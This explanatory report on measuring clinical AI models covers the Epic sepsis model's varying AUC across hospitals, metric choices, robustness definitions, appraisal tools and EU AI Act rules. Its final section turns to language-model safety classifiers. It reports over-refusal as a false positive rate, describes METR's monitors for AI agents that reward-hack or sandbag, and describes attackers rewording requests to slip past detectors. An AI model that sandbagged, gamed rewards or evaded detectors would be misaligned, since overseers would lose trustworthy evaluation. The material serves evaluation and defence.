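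All these rule-out results come from past readings, and radiologists may behave differently once the software is in place. *Triage with AI* estimates that ruling out 36% of mammograms would cause no additional missed cancers, but only if radiologists found 30% more cancers among the remaining images. Mastrianni and colleagues also expect radiologists to recall a larger share of the women they see, because they would know the software had already removed the clearest negatives.

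## The same kind of model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops, so many American hospitals run software that gives every patient a sepsis score several times an hour. One of the most widely used models comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Hundreds of hospitals have run the model, so independent researchers have been able to measure how much its AUC varies between hospitals.

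### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The first version, released in 2018, is a regression formula that gives a score from 0 to 100. Epic recommended alerting staff at a threshold between 5 and 8, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 sets of results from three independent studies and got an AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

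One of the three studies, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Only 183 of the flagged stays, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

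The developer, Epic, calculated its higher AUC using a different definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

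Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They gave each of 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan the highest score the model had produced up to a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
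| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so some of its high scores reflect a doctor's decision to treat. It ranked patients no better than chance before that decision.

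*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis in two Houston emergency departments came after sepsis had begun. Sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6% within six hours of an alert. The sensitivity would be lower if it counted patients with sepsis whose alert came at some other time. With them included, the model gave a timely alert for 550 of 5,433 patients with sepsis, or 10%.

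The model's performance also depended on the patients. The largest of the three pooled studies covered nine hospitals. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood tests whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder to tell which of them have it.

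### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 stays, including emergency visits, at four health systems that had all trained it locally. To compare the sites, they found the threshold that gave each one a sensitivity of 60%.

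| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per score, for sepsis within 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, 0.92, but its PPV was 20%. Oregon had a lower AUC but a PPV of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

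The second version had a higher AUC than the first at all four sites, but comparing its 0.82–0.92 with the first version's pooled 0.65 overstates the improvement. On the same patients at these sites, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops on a ward. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, while most at Michigan and Oregon, which are referral centres for complicated illness, began later.

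The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before having a blood count. They did this on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so the 60% sensitivity at Michigan corresponds to about 42% of all its sepsis cases.

The number of alerts is still a problem. For every score above the threshold that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours, 20 to 34 were not. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the total, but the PPV remained low.

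### One model with an AUC of 0.86 and 0.62

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a day gets nearly a hundred scores. To calculate an AUC, researchers must decide which of them to count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated the AUC in two ways on the same 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. The hospitals were running version 2 of the model without showing its scores to staff, and hadn't trained it on local patients.

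The usual method gives each stay one score. For patients who develop sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, it is the highest score of the whole stay. The second method evaluates the model every hour, starting two hours after admission. It tests how well each patient's highest score from the past two hours predicts whether sepsis will begin in the next eight. The researchers calculated the results separately for each hour and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

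| | Per stay | Per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

A small example shows how this can happen. One patient develops sepsis at 16:00 and another goes home well at the same time. The model scored both of them four times:

| | 06:00 | 10:00 | 12:00 | 14:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
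| Develops sepsis at 16:00 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Goes home well | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

With one score per stay, the first patient gets 40 and the second gets 20. The model ranks them correctly, so the AUC is 1. The only flagged patient has sepsis, so the PPV is 100%.

When each prediction is counted separately, the model ranks the two patients wrongly at 10:00 and 12:00 and correctly at 14:00, so its average AUC is 1/3. There is nothing to rank at 06:00 because neither patient is within eight hours of sepsis. The score of 30 at 06:00 now counts as a false alarm because sepsis is ten hours away, which lowers the PPV to 50%. The per-stay method did not count that false alarm or the two low scores that followed it.

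Taking the highest score measures whether the model gave a high score at some point before the sepsis, rather than whether a given score predicts sepsis in the next eight hours. A doctor looking at a score can't know whether it will be the highest. At the Boston hospitals, the alerts that preceded sepsis came a median of two hours before it, so many of these patients probably had low scores for most of the eight-hour window.

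A patient's highest score also depends on how many scores the patient has. Suppose a model assigned scores at random. A patient with sepsis has up to 32 scores in the eight-hour window, and a patient without it who stays 4.7 hours, the median at these hospitals, has about 19. Each of these 51 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with sepsis has the highest score 32 times out of 51, which gives the random model an AUC of 0.63.

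This bias can also go the other way. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while those without sepsis stayed for a median of 86. If a model gave random scores every 20 minutes, a typical patient with sepsis would have 15 scores before meeting the criteria, a typical patient without it would have 258, and the AUC would be about 0.05. Real scores change slowly, which makes the effect much weaker, but it may partly explain the first Epic model's AUC of 0.62.

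Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the per-stay AUC doesn't match any coherent clinical decision, because its sensitivity and specificity cover different lengths of time. They accept that the per-prediction figures have problems too, since they depend on the chosen time windows. The large drop in AUC may be unusual. At the four health systems with locally trained models, going from stays to individual predictions with a 12-hour window lowered the AUC by only 0.04 to 0.07. PPV fell just as steeply there, from 13–26% to 3–5%, because a much smaller share of individual scores than of stays is followed by sepsis within the time allowed.

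The per-stay PPV is closer to what a hospital needs if it wants a daily list of patients to watch. If each alert interrupts a nurse, the per-prediction PPV is more relevant, although it counts a patient whose score stays high for five hours as five alerts. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for this reason. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct.

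### What to expect at the next hospital

A hospital considering a sepsis model wants to know how well it will work there. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, September 2026), a meta-analysis of 34 studies of different models, found an average AUC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983.

The confidence interval shows how precisely these studies estimate the mean AUC across all such models and settings. The prediction interval gives a likely range for the AUC in a new setting, where it could be well above or below the mean.

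We can reproduce both from the published figures using the log-odds of the AUC, ln[AUC/(1 − AUC)], so that no interval can go past 1. On this scale, the average is 2.35, with a standard error of about 0.14, and the variance between studies is 0.665. For 34 studies, the multiplier is 2.03 rather than the usual 1.96.

Confidence interval: 2.35 ± 2.03 × 0.14

Prediction interval: 2.35 ± 2.03 × √(0.14² + 0.665)

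More studies would shrink the 0.14 towards zero, but they wouldn't shrink the 0.665, which measures real differences between models and settings. Even with unlimited studies, the prediction interval would still run from about 0.68 to 0.98.

The average probably overstates how well a model would perform in a working hospital. Most studies tested a model on old data from the place where it was developed, and when a study had several models, Lee and colleagues often used the best one. Many studies also reused the same public datasets, but keeping only one study per public dataset barely changed the result, giving an average of 0.923 and a prediction interval of 0.683 to 0.985.

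That interval mixes differences between hospitals with differences between models. To separate them, we need results for the same model at many sites. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,603 validations of 469 models for cardiovascular disease. The standard deviation of a single model's AUC across sites was typically about 0.055. Even a standard deviation of 0.05 means that a model with an average AUC of 0.7 can be expected to score anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 at a new site, no matter how many validations it has already had.

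Half of these models had been validated only once or twice. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that with fewer than five validations, the usual methods grossly underestimate the uncertainty, because the variation between sites can't be estimated from so few. They suggest using the typical between-site spread of the other models instead.

The first Epic model fits this pattern. The 11 AUCs that Patel and colleagues pooled have a standard deviation of 0.063, which gives a rough prediction interval of 0.50 to 0.80. Their confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 would have been a poor guide for the two hospitals where the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56. Even the prediction interval may be too narrow, because two of the 11 results come from overlapping periods at Michigan. The first version also later reached 0.84 at one of the four health systems, under a different definition of sepsis and with emergency visits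 included.

### How pooling hides subgroups

Differences like these also exist inside a hospital, where a single AUC can hide them. Suppose ward A has 100 patients, 50 of them ill, and the model gives all 100 a score of 0.8. Ward B also has 100 patients, 5 of them ill, and all 100 get a score of 0.1. Within each ward all patients are tied, so the AUC is 0.5 and the scores don't separate the ill from the healthy.

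Now pool the wards. There are 55 ill patients and 145 healthy ones, which makes 7,975 pairs:

| Ill patient in | Healthy patient in | Pairs | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| A | A | 2,500 | 1,250 (ties) |
| B | B | 475 | 237.5 (ties) |
| B | A | 250 | 0 |

The total credit is 6,237.5, so the pooled AUC is 0.78. All of the model's apparent skill comes from separating patients by ward, and the staff already know which ward each patient is in. At a threshold of 0.8, the model would flag everyone in ward A and nobody in ward B, with a sensitivity of 91%.

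Something similar happened at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 for a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 stays there. About two thirds of the stays were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. Much of the 0.89 therefore comes from ranking admitted patients above those well enough to go home.

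That is still useful to an emergency doctor, who doesn't know at the outset which patients will be admitted. But a ward doctor sees only admitted patients, for whom 0.75 is the more relevant figure. A similar effect partly explains the Boston study's per-prediction AUC, which compares patients still in hospital at the same hour of their stay, when many of the healthiest have gone home.

Performance also varied with age, which the overall AUC doesn't show. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the per-stay AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. In the oldest group, the threshold of 25 caught 67% of cases and wrongly flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis. In patients under 34, it caught only 35% of cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis.

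A Spanish hospital's own sepsis model had a similar spread in performance. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on medical wards and 0.857 in critical care. They also found that pooling data across departments can hide a useful signal. A standard consciousness score was not significantly linked with sepsis across the whole hospital, but it was in eight of the nine departments they examined.

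The mammography software that Mastrianni and colleagues tested on Swedish data did worse on the densest breasts than its overall AUC suggested. Radiologists routinely record breast density, so a hospital can check for this. Poor performance is harder to find in a group that nobody has thought to record, such as patients whose scans share some unnoticed feature.

An algorithm can search for such groups, which can then be tested on new people. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) did this for cardiovascular risk. It used American health survey data to find the kinds of people whom a model ranks well or badly, then applied the same grouping to 355,122 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. For deaths from cardiovascular disease, the AUC was 0.761 in the group the model was expected to rank well and 0.708 in the other. Because the gap also appeared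 in a different country, it is unlikely that the search had found only noise.

### Uncertain diagnoses and missing outcomes

All the sepsis figures depend on deciding who had sepsis, and there is no definitive test for it. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same stays under three official definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
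| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing the definition alone changed the AUC by 0.09, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. A hospital comparing two published AUCs therefore needs to check that both studies used the same definition.

The definitions also depend on what doctors do. The Sepsis-3 criteria in these studies require someone to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the staff miss a case completely, the patient counts as not having sepsis, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm.

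Live alerts can cause the opposite error. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who is ill for some other reason. The patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, and the prediction is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found that the rate of sepsis stayed the same after the switch to version 2, which is reassuring, but the older model had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so alerts could have affected the earlier rate too.

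Running the model silently, as the Boston and Mass General Brigham studies did, avoids this problem but doesn't remove the influence of doctors' own suspicions. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for Sepsis-3 held steady when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only those from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they begin to suspect sepsis.

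A silent test can't show whether alerts help patients, however, and none of these validation studies measured that. Dutta and colleagues know of one study suggesting that an Epic sepsis model improved outcomes. After a hospital introduced alerts, the odds that a patient with sepsis would die there fell by 44%. But the study compared outcomes before and after the change, and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff become more aware of sepsis, they also diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and the hospital then starts counting another 60 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive. The odds of death fall by 43%, even though the number of deaths stays the same.

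The evidence for other models is mixed. Lee and colleagues report that a randomised trial of NAVOY Sepsis found no consistent reduction in deaths. Studies of two others, TREWS and COMPOSER, suggest that the effect on patients depends partly on how clinicians respond to the alerts and how well the system fits into their work, neither of which AUC measures.

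## What reviews find in practice and what standards ask for

Published sepsis results are hard to compare partly because researchers define sepsis in different ways. They also use the word "robust" in different ways, which causes the same problem. Balendran and colleagues searched three databases in March 2023 for studies of robustness in medical machine learning. They found 8,585 records and kept 274 studies after removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit. Because a study could cover several models, types of data or kinds of robustness, they counted 526 combinations and calculated the review's percentages from that total.

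The studies used "robustness" to mean eight different things. The review lists the studies' measures in a supplement, and the last column here gives one suitable measure for each concept.

| Concept | Example from the review | A suitable measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input perturbations | Noise, blur or compression in an image | Accuracy on damaged inputs |
| Missing data | Some of a patient's tests are unavailable | AUC as inputs drop out |
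| Label noise | Experts disagree about the training diagnoses | Accuracy after training on corrupted labels |
| Imbalanced data | Only 11% of COVID-19 patients in the data died | Sensitivity for the rare outcome |
| Feature extraction and selection | Different samples may favour different genes | Overlap between the selected features |
| Model specification and learning | Results may depend on the training settings | Spread of AUC across settings |
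| External data and domain shift | Other scanners, age groups or types of admission | AUC and calibration at a new site |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone swaps words in a clinical note | Robust accuracy |

Input perturbations were the most common concept, with 27% of the combinations, and imbalanced data the least common, with 3%.

Two papers can therefore use "robust" to mean different things. In one, it might mean that the method picks the same genes from every sample of patients, and in the other, that blurring an X-ray rarely changes the classifier's answer. Neither result shows whether the classifier will work on a particular hospital's patients. The meaning also varies by field. For data on genes, proteins and other molecules, 22% of the combinations concerned feature selection, and three of the eight concepts never came up. For images, 22% concerned adversarial attacks.

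Adversarial attacks came up only for deep learning models, in 15% of the combinations involving those models. That is about 40 of the 526 combinations overall, or 8%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the review left out papers that only proposed a new attack. Balendran and colleagues say real clinics don't encounter such attacks, since the people who create them are usually developing or testing models. Adversarial distance and certified radius have the most developed mathematics of any robustness scores, but they cover a small part of what medical researchers mean by robustness.

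Usage is probably messier than the table shows. The review excluded papers that used "robust" too vaguely to classify, and it didn't search for related words such as "stability" and "reliability".

### Tests that follow a specification

One response is to state in advance what a particular model has to withstand. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose this for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They looked at more than 50 such models in biomedicine and found no robustness tests at all for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets. Only 9.8% had results on data from an external site, and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data. (The percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would make that five models and three.)

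Similar performance on several datasets is weak evidence because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. If two collections of X-rays come from similar scanners and similar patients, a model that does well on both may still fail at a third hospital.

Xian and colleagues also doubt the value of testing every change up to some distance, because many of those changes would never occur in practice. Their alternative is a robustness specification, a list of the situations that matter most for one task. To write it, developers need to identify what could degrade the data and which aspect of performance they have to protect. One of their two examples is an imagined assistant that drafts radiology reports from MRI scans. Its specification includes:

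- scans from the four largest makers of MRI scanners
- differences in contrast, cropping and resolution
- common imaging artefacts, although the assistant may refuse if the image is too poor
- conversations of up to 15 turns that compare up to five images
- off-topic requests and images that aren't MRI scans.

Each item then becomes a few quantitative tests. For the first item, a tester could measure how often the assistant misses a tumour on each maker's scans and report the highest of the four miss rates.

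The numbers in this specification set the range of the tests but not how well the assistant has to do on them. The specification also allows the assistant to refuse scans. An assistant that refused every slightly blurred scan would make no errors on those scans, so a tester has to report refusals as well as errors.

A specification covers only the problems its writers foresee, and a developer could write one that its own model already meets. Xian and colleagues propose that the research community endorse specifications, which would help with the second weakness. They present no evidence yet that models tested against specifications fail less often in use.

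### What reporting and appraisal tools ask

Researchers already have two common checklists for ordinary prediction models. TRIPOD+AI is a guideline on what a study should report, and *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging how far to trust the results. PROBAST+AI was developed through three rounds of surveys, the largest with 144 respondents, and a consensus meeting.

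The tool has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Several of the 18 bear on problems in the ovarian cancer and sepsis studies:

| Question about the evaluation | Where it would matter |
| --- | --- |
| Did researchers avoid testing only on the data they used to build the model? | ADNEX looked perfectly calibrated overall on the women used to recalibrate it |
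| Were the inputs available at the time of intended use? | The first Epic model used antibiotics, which doctors give once they suspect infection |
| Did the exclusions leave a representative dataset? | The test of Epic's second version left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases |
| Did researchers evaluate performance appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit? | Many studies report only an AUC |

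"Discrimination" here is what AUC measures. The tool's glossary, which draws on TRIPOD+AI, also mentions calibration plots, the Brier score and decision curves. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a similar set for STRATOS, but the agreement isn't independent, because Van Calster also co-wrote PROBAST+AI.

PROBAST+AI assesses whether a study's estimates are likely to be biased, not whether the model is good. A careful study could get a favourable rating even if it showed that a model has an AUC of 0.55 and is worse than using no model. None of its 34 questions covers damaged inputs or attacks, and a study can satisfy all of them without testing most of the eight kinds of robustness.

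### What the law and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement, but in general terms. Its Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which include diagnostic software if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

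Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't name any metrics, so it leaves open whether a provider should declare an AUC, a sensitivity or something else. It also doesn't explain how to declare accuracy that varies between hospitals, as the second Epic model's did.

On robustness, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests measures such as backup plans. It covers adversarial examples separately, under cybersecurity, and requires providers to take measures against them "where appropriate". Machine learning researchers would call both robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the legal terms with the technical ones, partly to help those writing standards and benchmarks.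 The Act tells the Commission to encourage such benchmarks but doesn't contain any.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

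Even then, it won't cover every model in use. A company that sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also lets the Commission limit parts of Article 15 where a product's own safety law, such as medical device law, already gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

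TS 4213, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC in 2022, specifies methods for measuring how well classifiers perform. The two bodies confirmed it in 2025 but have marked it for revision. Its contents list includes the purpose and process of an assessment under general principles.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods for proving that a neural network has some property for every input in a defined region, such as a certified radius around a scan. The standard lists four kinds of property (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability). It also has a separate section on the "domain", the region that the proof covers, but someone still has to decide which region matters for patients.

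Article 15, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI set no numerical pass mark, and both ISO/IEC documents have a stated scope of methods rather than minimum scores. The Act's harmonised standards could still set a pass mark, and a provider who follows those standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

### Should there be a common score?

A common score would make models easier to compare, provided everyone calculated it the same way. RobustBench can rank networks because it runs the same attacks, at the same size, on all of them. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one measure calculated in two ways. A model that distinguishes three types of irregular heartbeat has an F1 score of 0.80 if all patients' results are pooled and 0.72 if each type counts equally, because it does worse on the rarer types. Two papers that named only the measure could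 report these scores for the same model and seem to disagree.

Fixing the definition of the outcome and the time window in advance would also make developers more accountable. Epic used its own definition of sepsis to calculate the AUC of its first sepsis model, and independent studies later got much lower figures. If the definition and time window had been fixed beforehand, hospitals could have held Epic to an AUC that meant the same thing to both sides.

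Selective reporting may be the best reason for a common score. Moons and colleagues describe overinterpretation as a systematic problem in studies of prediction models, and having many measures to choose from makes it easier. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one but has a 5% chance of looking significantly better on any given measure by luck. If a developer tries ten independent measures, the chance that at least one favours the new model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 32, the number Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, it is 81%. Real measures overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but still well above the 5% for a single measure chosen beforehand.

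A common score has to suit every use, but Fazilati and colleagues argue that the choice of measures should depend on whether a clinic wants a model for screening, triage, a second reading or confirming a diagnosis. Of the two mammography products, one had the higher AUC and the other cleared more healthy women without missing a cancer, so either measure would mislead some hospitals if it became the common score. A common robustness score would also need weights for eight properties, and resistance to attacks that no hospital has seen could offset a model's failure at new hospitals.

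Developers may also start to optimize for whichever score is used to judge their classifiers, and experiments with average certified radius showed that they can raise a score by neglecting hard cases.

Another problem with a fixed pass mark is that AUC varies between sites. Suppose the pass mark is 0.80 and a model's AUC averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between hospitals. If the AUCs follow a normal distribution, the model passes at 16% of hospitals. A developer who tests it at five hospitals has a 58% chance of at least one pass. A better model that averages 0.85 would fail at 16% of hospitals. A regulator would have to specify the test sites as well as the score.

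A short list of measures can provide most of the benefits of a single number. If developers have to commit to the list, with fixed definitions, and publish every result, they can't hide the unfavourable ones, and hospitals can compare models one measure at a time. But the list doesn't give an overall ranking, so a hospital choosing between the two mammography products would have to decide whether it wanted the software to rank women or to clear them.

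Pass marks make more sense when they are set for one task in one population. For net benefit, a natural pass mark is doing better than both treating everyone and treating nobody. ADNEX narrowly passed that test among women already due to have surgery, but a clinic with a different mix of patients would have to run the test again.

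## Single scores for the safety of language models

Companies that run language models, the systems behind chatbots, can use one classifier to catch harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon, and another to catch harmful answers. Like the mammography software, these classifiers produce scores and need a decision threshold, but harmful requests may be far rarer than cancers.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 1 in 112, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

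Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If the chatbot refuses every flagged request, nearly 10,000 people with ordinary questions get no answer. If a flag only triggers a second, more careful check, 1% may be fine.

### Equal AUCs, different detectors

An operator who can tolerate about 1,000 wrong flags per million requests needs a false positive rate of 0.1%. The part of the ROC curve up to that rate covers a thousandth of the curve's width, so it contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC.

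Suppose detectors A and B each sort requests into a high group and a low group. Detector A puts 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones in the high group, while detector B puts 99.9% and 10% there. Both have an AUC of 0.95, so they rank pairs of harmful and harmless requests equally well. On this graph, each labelled step to the right multiplies the false positive rate by ten:

```
sensitivity
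100% |                              BBBBBBBB***
 90% |          AAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAA
 80% |                             B
 70% |         A
 60% |        A                   B
 50% |       A                   B
 40% |      A                   B
 30% |     A                  BB
 20% |   AA                 BB
 10% |AAA              BBBBB
  0% |BBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBB
     +-----------------------------------------
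    0.01%     0.1%       1%        10%      100%
                 false positive rate
```

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detector A catches 90% of harmful requests. Detector B's high-scoring group is 100 times too big for that rate, so the operator could act on only a random hundredth of it and would catch 1% of harmful requests. But if the operator can check 10% of all traffic, detector B misses 1 harmful request in 1,000, while detector A misses about 1 in 11.

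METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports both an AUC and a sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate for a related task (METR, 2025). It collected 10,919 records of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) working on software and research problems. It then used language models as monitors to detect two kinds of misbehaviour in these records, reward hacking and sandbagging. In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. In sandbagging, a model deliberately performs below its ability. The best monitors had AUCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

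If 1% of an operator's runs were bad, at most about 15% of the flags at that setting would be right. If 1 in 10,000 were bad, about 1 flag in 560 would be right. The sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.1% can't be higher than at 5%, but neither figure rules out that it is much lower. The results also depend on what the monitor can read. Access to the agent's written reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging, which often leaves no sign in the output, but made little difference for reward hacking.

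Measuring such low false positive rates takes many harmless examples. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 harmless requests, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Even with no wrong flags, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless requests to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A chatbot that decides for itself whether to answer is also a classifier. The share of harmful requests it refuses is its sensitivity, and the share of harmless ones it refuses, often called over-refusal, is its false positive rate. A developer who reports only sensitivity can get a perfect score with a chatbot that refuses everything.

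In medicine, an unnecessary refusal can itself do harm. *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety of a clinical assistant as avoiding harmful recommendations and recognising cases that need a human. It measures robustness separately, as stability when someone rephrases a question or adds misleading answer options. A third measure, consistency, is whether repeated runs on the same question reach the same conclusion, so an assistant can be perfectly consistent while giving the same dangerous advice every time.

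Even measures of correct answers can rank models differently. Meng and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3-70B, a large language model, one further trained with a method called DPO and the other with one called PPO. The DPO version scored higher on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions (81.5% against 73.4%), but lower on complex diagnostic cases (50.8% against 54.6%).

In their own system, ten small models debate each case, and two of them check for safety. Removing those two lowered accuracy on MedQA only from 84.6% to 83.4%, so a hospital that tracked only this figure would hardly notice that the safety check was gone. Accuracy fell more on a set of expert-level biology questions, from 70.1% to 59.0%.

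### Measuring the size of a change to a text

A detector's sensitivity on a fixed set of harmful requests can overstate how well it stops someone who keeps rewording a request until it gets through. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts would pass about 65% of the time. Measuring a detector's robustness to rewording requires a distance between texts.

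Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, allows three kinds of distance between texts. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Changing "stop" to "start", for example, takes three edits. A semantic distance is meant to measure the difference in meaning, usually by comparing the texts' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text.

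For a chosen distance and limit, Maloyan defines a robustness score R as the share of inputs for which no change within the limit alters the model's decision. V is the share of attacks that produce an undesirable result. If the model never produces one on unaltered inputs, and every attack stays within the limit, then

V ≤ 1 − R

If the model gives an undesirable result on a share β of the unaltered inputs, the bound becomes V ≤ β + 1 − R.

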